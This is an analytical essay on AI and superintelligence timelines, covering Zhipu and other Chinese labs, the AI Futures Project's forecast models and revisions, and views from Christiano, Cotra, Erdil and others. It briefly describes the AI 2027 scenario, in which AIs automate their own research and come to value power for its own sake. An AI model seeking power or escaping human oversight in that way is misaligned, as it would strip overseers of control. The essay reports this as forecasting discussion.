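Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. In 星島頭條's *智譜曾穿招股價後反彈 稱中國十大互聯網公司、9家是核心客戶* (2026), Zhang said that few companies were still really investing in AGI and that Zhipu would focus on raising the "upper bound of intelligence" of its basic models.

Two days later, Tang warned the Beijing conference against reading too much into the success of China's open models, which anyone can download. American developers keep most of their models closed, he said, and the gap "might still be widening". Bloomberg's report on the event focused on this warning. Tang was talking about which country is ahead, and superintelligence could still arrive early outside China if American companies were pulling away.

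By the summer his tone was very different. In an internal memo in July, Tang announced the "Touch High Plan", under which Zhipu would pursue AGI rather than short-term commercial gains. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. The plan has four parts:

- **Long tasks.** Models should manage large engineering projects as well as answer questions.
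- **Autonomous agents.** "Digital employees" should debate, divide up work and review one another's code.
- **Full self-training.** AI systems should create new knowledge by playing against one another.
- **Safety.** Controls should grow stronger as the models do.

In September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round, or close to $3 billion, on its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

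*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that, at the start of November, Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. A process that can produce AGI might well continue past it, so if Tang's plan worked in the next few years, Zhang's expectation for 2030 would be less likely to hold.

Zhang spoke on 9 November at a forum on culture and technology in Changsha. 王, 何 and colleagues (2026), in *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*, reported that he saw many challenges on the way to AGI and grouped them into four tasks, essentially the four parts of Tang's plan. On self-training, he spoke of turning computing power into fuel for AI's continuing evolution. On safety, he said developers should advance superintelligence together with "superalignment", which means making systems smarter than humans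 act as humans intend.

In 2025 Zhang treated superintelligence as too vague a term to put a date on, but in his Changsha speech he described it as something to build, along with corresponding safety work. He gave no date and, in the reported remarks, didn't mention his earlier comments about 2030. Because he was following the company's plan so closely, the speech is only weak evidence that his own forecast has changed.

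### Superintelligence in other Chinese companies

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company run by Eddie Wu, has been more willing than Zhang to adopt the term, though embracing ASI as a goal is not the same as forecasting when it will arrive. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, noted that within days of Zhang's remark, NBC News was examining Alibaba's public embrace of both AGI and ASI, which challenged the common idea that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

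At the January conference, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, argued that AI was already helping to improve itself, though gradually rather than in a sudden leap. As an example, he said that Claude had written 95% of the code of its own project. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, also thought that progress was roughly linear. He believed people experienced it as exponential because a small improvement in coding can be very valuable. If Yao and Lin are right about the pace, an intelligence explosion looks less likely.

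Zhang's complaint about vagueness can't be the only reason for declining to name a year, because a strict definition doesn't necessarily make Chinese writers more willing to give one. In *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 column in Yicai Global, Yang Yanqing and An Xu define ASI as a system that consistently outperforms organizations of tens of thousands of top experts in almost all cognitive domains. They propose testing whether a system can work out the axioms of a science from early physical observations without reading any human scientific literature. They expect progress to come from larger scale, new architectures, self-improvement and cooperation among many AI agents, and they list the supply of data, chips and energy and investors' need for a return as obstacles. Yet they report that researchers see little scientific value in predicting exactly when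 a singularity will occur.

According to CNA, the September paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and other institutions sets out five stages of recursive self-improvement, from an AI that carries out procedures designed by engineers to one that keeps refining its methods of improvement. The researchers give no timetable, but they think the path is fairly clear in software and much harder in robotics and scientific discovery, which is similar to Zhang's view that progress will be uneven.

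The AI safety researcher Jacques Thibodeau says Chinese labs take AGI seriously but not yet ASI. That describes Zhipu fairly well, at least until November, since its plans are nearly all about AGI. It fits Alibaba's public statements less well. It also doesn't fit Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, who plainly takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. In September 2026 he wrote a widely read blog post, on his own behalf and not DeepSeek's, about how people might live alongside such AI. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes him as expecting AI to write them as well as he does within six months or a year.

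### Possible reasons for Zhang's caution

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Lin estimated that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and said serving customers used most of his team's share. He put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, and considered that optimistic. Yao thought the chance was quite high, but only if China could solve problems such as making its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the *South China Morning Post* in September that American companies still seemed several months ahead.

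All of this is relevant to whether a Chinese company will build superintelligent AI first, but it doesn't explain Zhang's remark well, because he was talking about AI in general. He also said in his interview that access to computing power had improved, and he named algorithms as the current worry, which makes it less likely that a shortage of chips in China had made him more pessimistic about progress everywhere.

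Commercial focus is a better-supported explanation, because Zhang describes it himself. He told Fang that American companies concentrate huge sums on reaching the frontier, while Chinese ones have to earn a return at each stage, or "keep laying eggs along the way". An executive who thinks like this has little need for a date for superintelligence. At the GLM-4.6 release he also talked about business clients and a new subscription for programmers. But Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* presents Zhipu as an exception to the Chinese preference for wide adoption, and the company still gave no date after it renounced quick profits from applications. Commercial focus may account for some of Zhang's tone in 2025, but it can't explain his silence in November 2026.

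Political pressure is the explanation with the least evidence. Zhang noted that Chinese policymakers talk a lot about using AI in every industry, which may encourage executives to emphasize practical benefits. Liu cut short a passage about communism in his post because he feared the censors. But the post stayed online for at least several days, Alibaba has publicly made superintelligence a goal, and Zhang used the word to an audience in Changsha. The subject is evidently not forbidden, though executives might still avoid dates for unstated political reasons.

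Zhang may also simply dislike giving dates for things he can't define or foresee. When Fang asked him about self-driving cars, he said that replacing human drivers might be possible, but that one would first have to define "full autonomy". On the day Zhipu's shares began trading, he told investors that no company in the industry could give a date for steady profits, though they would have welcomed one.

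## Forecasts that put the decisive step in 2027

Unlike Zhang Peng, who gives no date for superintelligence, the AI Futures Project gives dates to the month and publishes the model behind them. On 10 November 2026, its forecasters announced that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down. They treat this as the decisive step because a company with a SAR no longer needs people to improve its AI. Less than a year earlier, the group thought that even automating all coding, which is easier, would probably take until late 2029 or beyond.

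### The AI 2027 scenario and its critics

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and several others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI agents in the story improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion takes AI past human level around the middle of that year and to superintelligence by early 2028.

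A story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to one of its own plot points, in which the AIs come to value power and other things useful for almost any goal for their own sake. Any other specific guess about the AIs' goals would also have been unlikely. The dates came from numerical forecasts in the story's appendices, and those forecasts are easier to criticize.

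In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of these forecasts. Its main target was the way they extended METR's time-horizon trend, which tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took less time than the one before, and a curve like that shoots to infinity on a fixed date. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. An unlimited number of doublings then takes

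5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. The date therefore depends mostly on how much the curve is assumed to steepen, and hardly at all on what AI can do today.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded a few mistakes and some unclear explanations, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also thought it had been reasonable to publish a model with that level of polish.

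A smaller dispute was over titotal's claim that some of the project's outside reviewers had seen only bits of the work. A commenter pointed out that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, had received the full draft with all the background research, so "had read only bits" would be more accurate. In either case, Marcus's involvement did not mean that he endorsed the model.

Titotal was largely right about the quality of the model, though the conclusion the group defended has held up better than the calculations behind it. The group replaced the model six months later and acknowledged a bug and a mistaken assumption about diminishing returns. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030.

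### How the December 2025 model works

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, simulates the future many times, each time with different values drawn from ranges that a forecaster has chosen. The spread of the results is the forecast. The central quantity is "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, scaled up to reflect better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

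Each simulation first has to reach an Automated Coder (AC). The forecasters extend METR's trend and guess how long a time horizon an AC would need. They then allow for three things that could bend the line:

- Companies may run short of chips, money, energy or recruits, which would flatten it.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would steepen it.
- Horizons may grow faster than exponentially even without that help, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon.

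The last of these keeps the assumption that titotal criticized, and the results are still very sensitive to it. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to plain exponential growth delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. The horizon that an AC needs is also a guess. Kokotajlo used three years at an 80% success rate, but he wondered whether a month might be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

An AC can write the code for experiments quickly, but a company has only so many chips to run them on. The time from AC to SAR therefore depends on how much the company learns from each experiment, and so on research taste. The forecasters assume that the best human researcher gets roughly four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. A second setting, the slope, controls how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026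 Lifland set the slope at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3.

In December 2025 the group had little evidence about the slope, so it based its estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. Since then P-Zero Research has begun testing research taste directly. Its preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, though only on tasks whose answers a tester can verify. Lifland raised his estimate of the slope because of this work.

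The model's next stage after the SAR is recursive self-improvement. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed under Lifland's settings would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The model produces a set of dates, which the forecasters then adjust by hand. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He adjusted the later stages in the other direction, raising the chance that ASI would follow the AC within three years from 43% to 60%, because AI might also speed up the design and production of chips.

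The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the settings rest on data and that the rest are intuition. METR has measured the horizon trend, and there are figures for the growth of computing power. The horizon an AC needs, the degree of steepening and the slope of research taste are mostly judgment calls, and they have a large effect on the dates.

### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

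The old model, with its median settings, put the arrival of a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more capable than an AC, in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, assuming that a permanent doubling of research effort would permanently double the rate of progress. Three other changes added a year each: new settings for the time-horizon trend, slower growth in chips and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments use.

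This was a real change, and the group said better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had. But the forecasters' own estimates moved less than the model's. Lifland's went from 2030 to mid-2032, for slightly different milestones, and Kokotajlo's went from 2028 for the intelligence explosion to late 2029 for the AC. Newspapers that compared the old mode of 2027 with the new medians made the delay look longer than it was.

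The forecasts soon moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the AC forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so both forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an AC would need from three years to one. On a plain exponential trend, AI reaches the lower threshold log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months.

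Another reason for the group's shorter timelines was that events seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about 65% of its speed. At that pace, the AC would arrive in 2028. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-center construction. The group itself estimated that uplift, the speedup people get from using AI, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply from the project's side pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The AI Futures Project also conceded that *AI 2027* had set its starting figure for uplift too high, because it came out before a METR study in which AI slowed programmers down. That explains the 17%, but the prediction was still wrong on the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

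### One extrapolation worked through

By August the forecasters had come to prefer uplift to time horizons for predicting the AC. They had no clear idea what horizon an AC needs, and people disagreed too much about how the trend would steepen. An AC's uplift is easier to estimate because the AC has to replace a whole staff of coders.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part that grows is the uplift minus 1. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at the AC and *D* is the time in which the extra part doubles, the wait is

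*D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The AC then arrives in May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. In a METR study, AI sped programmers up by 4% to 20%, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's 5 months is a further compromise with researchers who thought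 growth was slower.

Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Extra uplift doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| The AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it by more than half adds only about four months, because growth is exponential. Today's uplift matters much more, and the available estimates of it vary very widely.

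The full model adds acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. For their August forecasts, the group combined the uplift method with time horizons and with revenue, and then adjusted the results by hand:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
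| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him a little more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group admitted that its members might have unconsciously favored their existing views, though they had mostly tried not to look at the results first.

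### The November update

Less than three months later, METR reported the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (If a doubling is split on a logarithmic scale, 80% of it is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because faster employees still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged that events overall were running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

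The group then forecast the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
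| Use Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if software alone can sustain the loop |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates differ partly because the methods treat future acceleration differently. The straight-line method assumes that research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, which is already faster than the historical rate, with no further acceleration from AI. The automation method also leaves out further acceleration. The AI Futures Model includes it, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Its matching runs also have a head start, because in the median run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

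Employees' estimates of uplift give the latest date. The group thinks that uplift may grow faster than the exponential rate assumed here but that the employees may be too optimistic, and these errors would partly cancel out. With the capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the date depends on when AI began to help. If it was already helping a year ago, as the employees reported, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If all the help came within the past year, uplift has been rising more steeply, and the SAR arrives in July.

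The February date is probably the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Filtering keeps those few runs and discards nearly all the others. The remaining runs are a good guide to what comes next if the model was basically right and only had some settings too low, but they may have matched the new figure by accident if its structure was wrong. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

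The group's filtered forecast also moved later when the group added a second condition, that the acceleration had been about 1.2 in May. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had climbed more steeply than that, and so kept climbing faster afterward. The second condition excluded those runs.

After weighing all this, the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that a TED-AI would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the group is urging companies and governments to bring one about. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that its modeling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

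The biggest weakness is the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If the speedup was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same logarithmic calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.23, which would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

### Christiano, Cotra and other forecasters

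Paul Christiano's estimate attracted at least as much attention as the group's. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a key technique behind ChatGPT, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Until this year he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In November he gave three public lectures, speaking only for himself. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI is beginning to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and that capabilities will probably grow much faster within a year or two.

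On Patel's podcast, he said that if development doesn't slow down, he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year", as quoted by Mowshowitz. By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything, which is close to ASI. He gave two recent reasons for the change in his views: how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

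Christiano's estimate carries some weight because he was once known for arguing that AI's takeoff would be slow. He now says the most obvious error in his old predictions was underestimating how fast things would move. Still, his estimate leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence won't arrive within the year, even if companies go as fast as they can.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 median for transformative AI was 2050, now works at METR. She said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The word "naively" marks this as a simple extrapolation rather than her forecast. She also wants much more and better evidence made public.

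Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version of METR's report, so outsiders can't check them. Mother Jones also noted that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The forecasts are also not independent. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both relied on METR's work, Cotra is employed there, and she and Christiano are married. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had studied a different company.

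Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the argument but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He points out that past observations are noisy and that, with exponential growth, small differences in acceleration can produce very different dates. In the worked example, for instance, a modest change in the doubling time moved the AC by six months.

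He has some grounds for complaining that forecasters should have listened to the companies sooner, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. But it made sense for forecasters to give more weight to METR's similar conclusion, which its researchers reached after 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave much later dates in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that came out before METR's report. The post defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander was most uncertain about how recursive self-improvement would go. With far more AI researchers than chips for them to use, progress might become extremely fast or fizzle out, and he didn't think anyone knew which.

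### Responsiveness or instability

Since the scenario came out, the group's two most prominent forecasters have moved later once and earlier three times:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
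| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, probably in 2027 | SAR, probably in 2027 |

Lifland's last revision is by far the largest. In August he thought it would probably take until 2030 to automate coding. By November he expected AI to automate all of AI research, a harder task, by the end of 2027.

It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, and Kokotajlo said in advance what evidence would change his. In December he wrote that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at the same pace, if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, or if good data on coding uplift supported doing so. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow. Instead they held, revenue kept growing quickly, and he shortened his timelines.

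In the same post, Kokotajlo said he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to move in that direction. Waiting to update was a small mistake, because a forecaster's current estimate should already include everything they know. He was waiting for more details, which is understandable, but his published median was probably later than what he believed.

The December 2025 revision looks more like instability. The group added five years to the model's date because it had found errors in its own work, while little had happened elsewhere to justify the change. A model whose date can move that far after corrections should have wide margins of error. The 2026 revisions owe much more to new evidence, but the group also changed its methods. It relied on time horizons in April, preferred uplift in August, and in November focused on research taste and a filtered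 version of a model that had just failed badly. Each change was defensible, but together they make it hard to build up a track record for any one method.

The ranges have held up better than the medians. In August, Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range for the AC was June 2027 to October 2070. A SAR in late 2027 would require an AC by then, which would be near the early edge of that range but still inside it. The figure of under 4% is more troubling, because it came from the most aggressive forecaster's settings and proved wrong in less than three months. If companies press ahead and still have no SAR by the end of 2028, the group will have made a second large error, this time by expecting too much progress.

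## Arguments for a longer wait

Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, more than a decade after the AI Futures Project's date for automated AI research. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have different doubts. They give no date, but they expect society to take decades to adapt to AI.

Some people might argue that superintelligence will take longer to build, that it will arrive gradually, or that its effects will be slow even if it arrives soon. None of these claims implies the others. The economist Noah Smith, for example, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects before long. He wrote this in September 2026 in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay in which the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that AI's feedback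 loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

### Erdil's case for 2040

In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that either number was high enough for the world to need a plan.

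If an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation almost at once, Erdil's forecast implies that the chance of full automation is about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. This drop makes sense for someone who isn't sure whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development. If it can, the acceleration should show up soon, so if it hasn't by 2029, only slower routes are left.

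Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo, and with Paul Christiano, is over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates. Recursive self-improvement continues for a long time through better software alone before it stalls, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate.

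*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that AI research is unlikely to be much easier to automate than other remote work, because a researcher's job is full of messy details besides writing code and interpreting results. Research also needs experiments and data, so a company that multiplied only the amount of thinking by thousands would soon be waiting for chips. Many of the most important improvements in algorithms seem to work only at large scale, so a company that couldn't expand its computing power might stop finding them.

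Erdil called these arguments "not very strong". He thought a software-only singularity would have about a 50% chance if they all failed, and he put its overall chance over the next decade at about 10%. That implies a 20% chance that all the arguments fail, and so an 80% chance that at least one holds. Three independent arguments could justify this even if each had only a 42% chance of being right, since 0.58³ is about 0.2. But two of his three depend on how much a shortage of chips would slow research, so they are probably either both right or both wrong, and 80% looks a little high.

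Kokotajlo replied that companies seem close to automating all of AI research. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then accelerate, probably by a lot, and weaknesses such as models' need for enormous amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly".

This reply is partly circular, because Kokotajlo expects acceleration to solve the shortage of data or chips, while Erdil worries that the shortage will prevent the acceleration. However, people learn new jobs from far less data than models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible, and automated researchers might discover how to achieve it without any new data from the real world.

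Patel had offered a different answer three days earlier, in a reply to critics of his own forecast. He pointed out that developers first got reasoning models working on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that the same methods later became useful in many other fields. If that happens again, a company can improve AI in general without first having an AI that can do all remote work. This weakens Erdil's first argument the most.

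For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are quite bold for someone whose median forecast is 2040, and they will be fairly easy to check.

### Where the extra years come from

In his 2025 essay, Erdil looked for a trend he could use to estimate how long it would take to automate remote work. No benchmark measured that, so he used the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people can do from home, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount.

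With steady exponential growth, the answer was seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown in a straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter, and on that trend the wait was centuries. Erdil thought this too pessimistic. He settled on a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and that the first doubling takes a year. Without a slowdown, the wait is seven years. If each doubling takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, it is

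1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26 years.

He cited the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. In the 25 years after the dot-com crash, it doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

The leading AI companies had not followed that path by the end of 2025, when their revenue was still growing roughly fourfold a year, but growth may now be slowing. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that AI progress had doubled.

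Erdil's second estimate starts from the human brain. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers easily do many tasks that people find hard, such as long division, but struggle with others that people do without thinking, such as crossing a crowded room. Erdil infers that AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on work that suits human brains better. In 2025 he estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the kind of research an AI agent does. An AI workforce might therefore need, at first, about as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced.

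By one estimate, a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which makes about 8 × 10^24 for everyone on Earth. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, or 2,000 times fewer. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, 20 years and a budget of $10 trillion a year would more than close the gap.

That threshold is probably too high. Most people don't work remotely, so AI could replace all remote workers with much less computing power. Adding up brains also ignores quality, since a few thousand AIs that thought 50 times as fast as the best scientists might do things that a billion ordinary minds couldn't. Even Narayanan, who also doubts that change will be sudden, rejects the premise. *At a glance*, a list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor, summarizes his January 2026 piece as arguing that Moravec's paradox is "neither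 true nor useful".

### Chips, memory and power

The world's supply of AI computing power has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or about ten doublings in a little over four years, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). If Nvidia's stock of chips had kept growing at that pace from the end of 2024, it would match the combined computing power of all human brains around the end of 2029, by Erdil's figures. His later date also depends on this growth slowing.

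One good reason to expect a longer wait is that the video game industry gave AI companies a ready supply of chip factories that can be converted only once. Before ChatGPT came out, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and they could switch to AI designs without much trouble. Once all the suitable factories are making AI chips, producing more will require building more factories. Data centers also need memory, electricity and a grid connection, none of which comes from converting a graphics chip production line.

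By the spring of 2026, the shortage of computing capacity was already affecting customers. Anthropic's services went down often, and its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent worse at least three times, once for more than a month. It was also taking over Colossus 1, a very large data center that Elon Musk's xAI could not put to use.

Power could be an even harder limit. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does about 10^15 operations a second and draws 700 watts, whereas a brain runs on about 20. Matching all the world's brains would take roughly one H100 per person:

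8 × 10^9 × 700 W = 5.6 × 10^12 W.

That is more than one and a half times the average output of all the world's power stations. Newer chips are more energy-efficient, so the real requirement would be lower, but it would have to fall enormously before the grid could supply it.

All this bears more directly on full automation than on superintelligence. Replacing the world's workers would take an enormous number of chips, but one company could automate its own research with a small fraction of them. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether that fraction is enough, and the evidence from Anthropic is mixed. According to Hyperdimensional, some critics of METR's report think Anthropic's spending on computing power explains its gains, since that spending is growing even faster. But Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth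 in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The same post cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

### Sceptics who have moved

Erdil has shortened his timelines. In April 2025 he put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 10% over ten years, and in November 2026 he put it at 10–20% over three years. His median has also moved, from about 2045 for the automation of all remote work to 2040 for full automation. If full automation includes physical work, his timeline has shortened by more than five years.

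Patel and Christiano, who had both expected slower progress, shortened their forecasts much more in 2026. Other sceptics haven't followed them. Narayanan and Kapoor had no forecast date to bring forward, and Noah Smith wrote after METR's report that he increasingly doubted that an intelligence explosion was the right thing to argue about.

### Why there may be no single moment

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and his colleagues published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026. They treat machine intelligence as a continuum, with AGI, at the level of a median human, as just one point on it. Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026) reports that Legg and his colleagues expect a series of social changes as AI helps make discoveries in many fields at once. They deliberately give no dates and accept that current methods may reach their limits before the end of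 the decade.

Someone who expects very fast progress can agree with most of this. Legg and his colleagues can't rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating. Better systems might then follow AGI so quickly that no single arrival would stand out. Demis Hassabis, who heads their company, said that month that AGI might come in 2030, "plus or minus a year", as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. In January he had thought AGI might still need one or two big breakthroughs.

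Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligent AI will arrive at a single moment, but they base their doubt on what people do with AI. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act largely on its own.

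Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The text of the talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), describes four stages. First, developers improve the models. Companies then turn the models into products, such as coding agents that programmers can use all day. Next, early adopters learn how to work with the products, usually after some false starts. Finally, whole organizations change, a stage Narayanan calls adaptation. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really begun, even in software.

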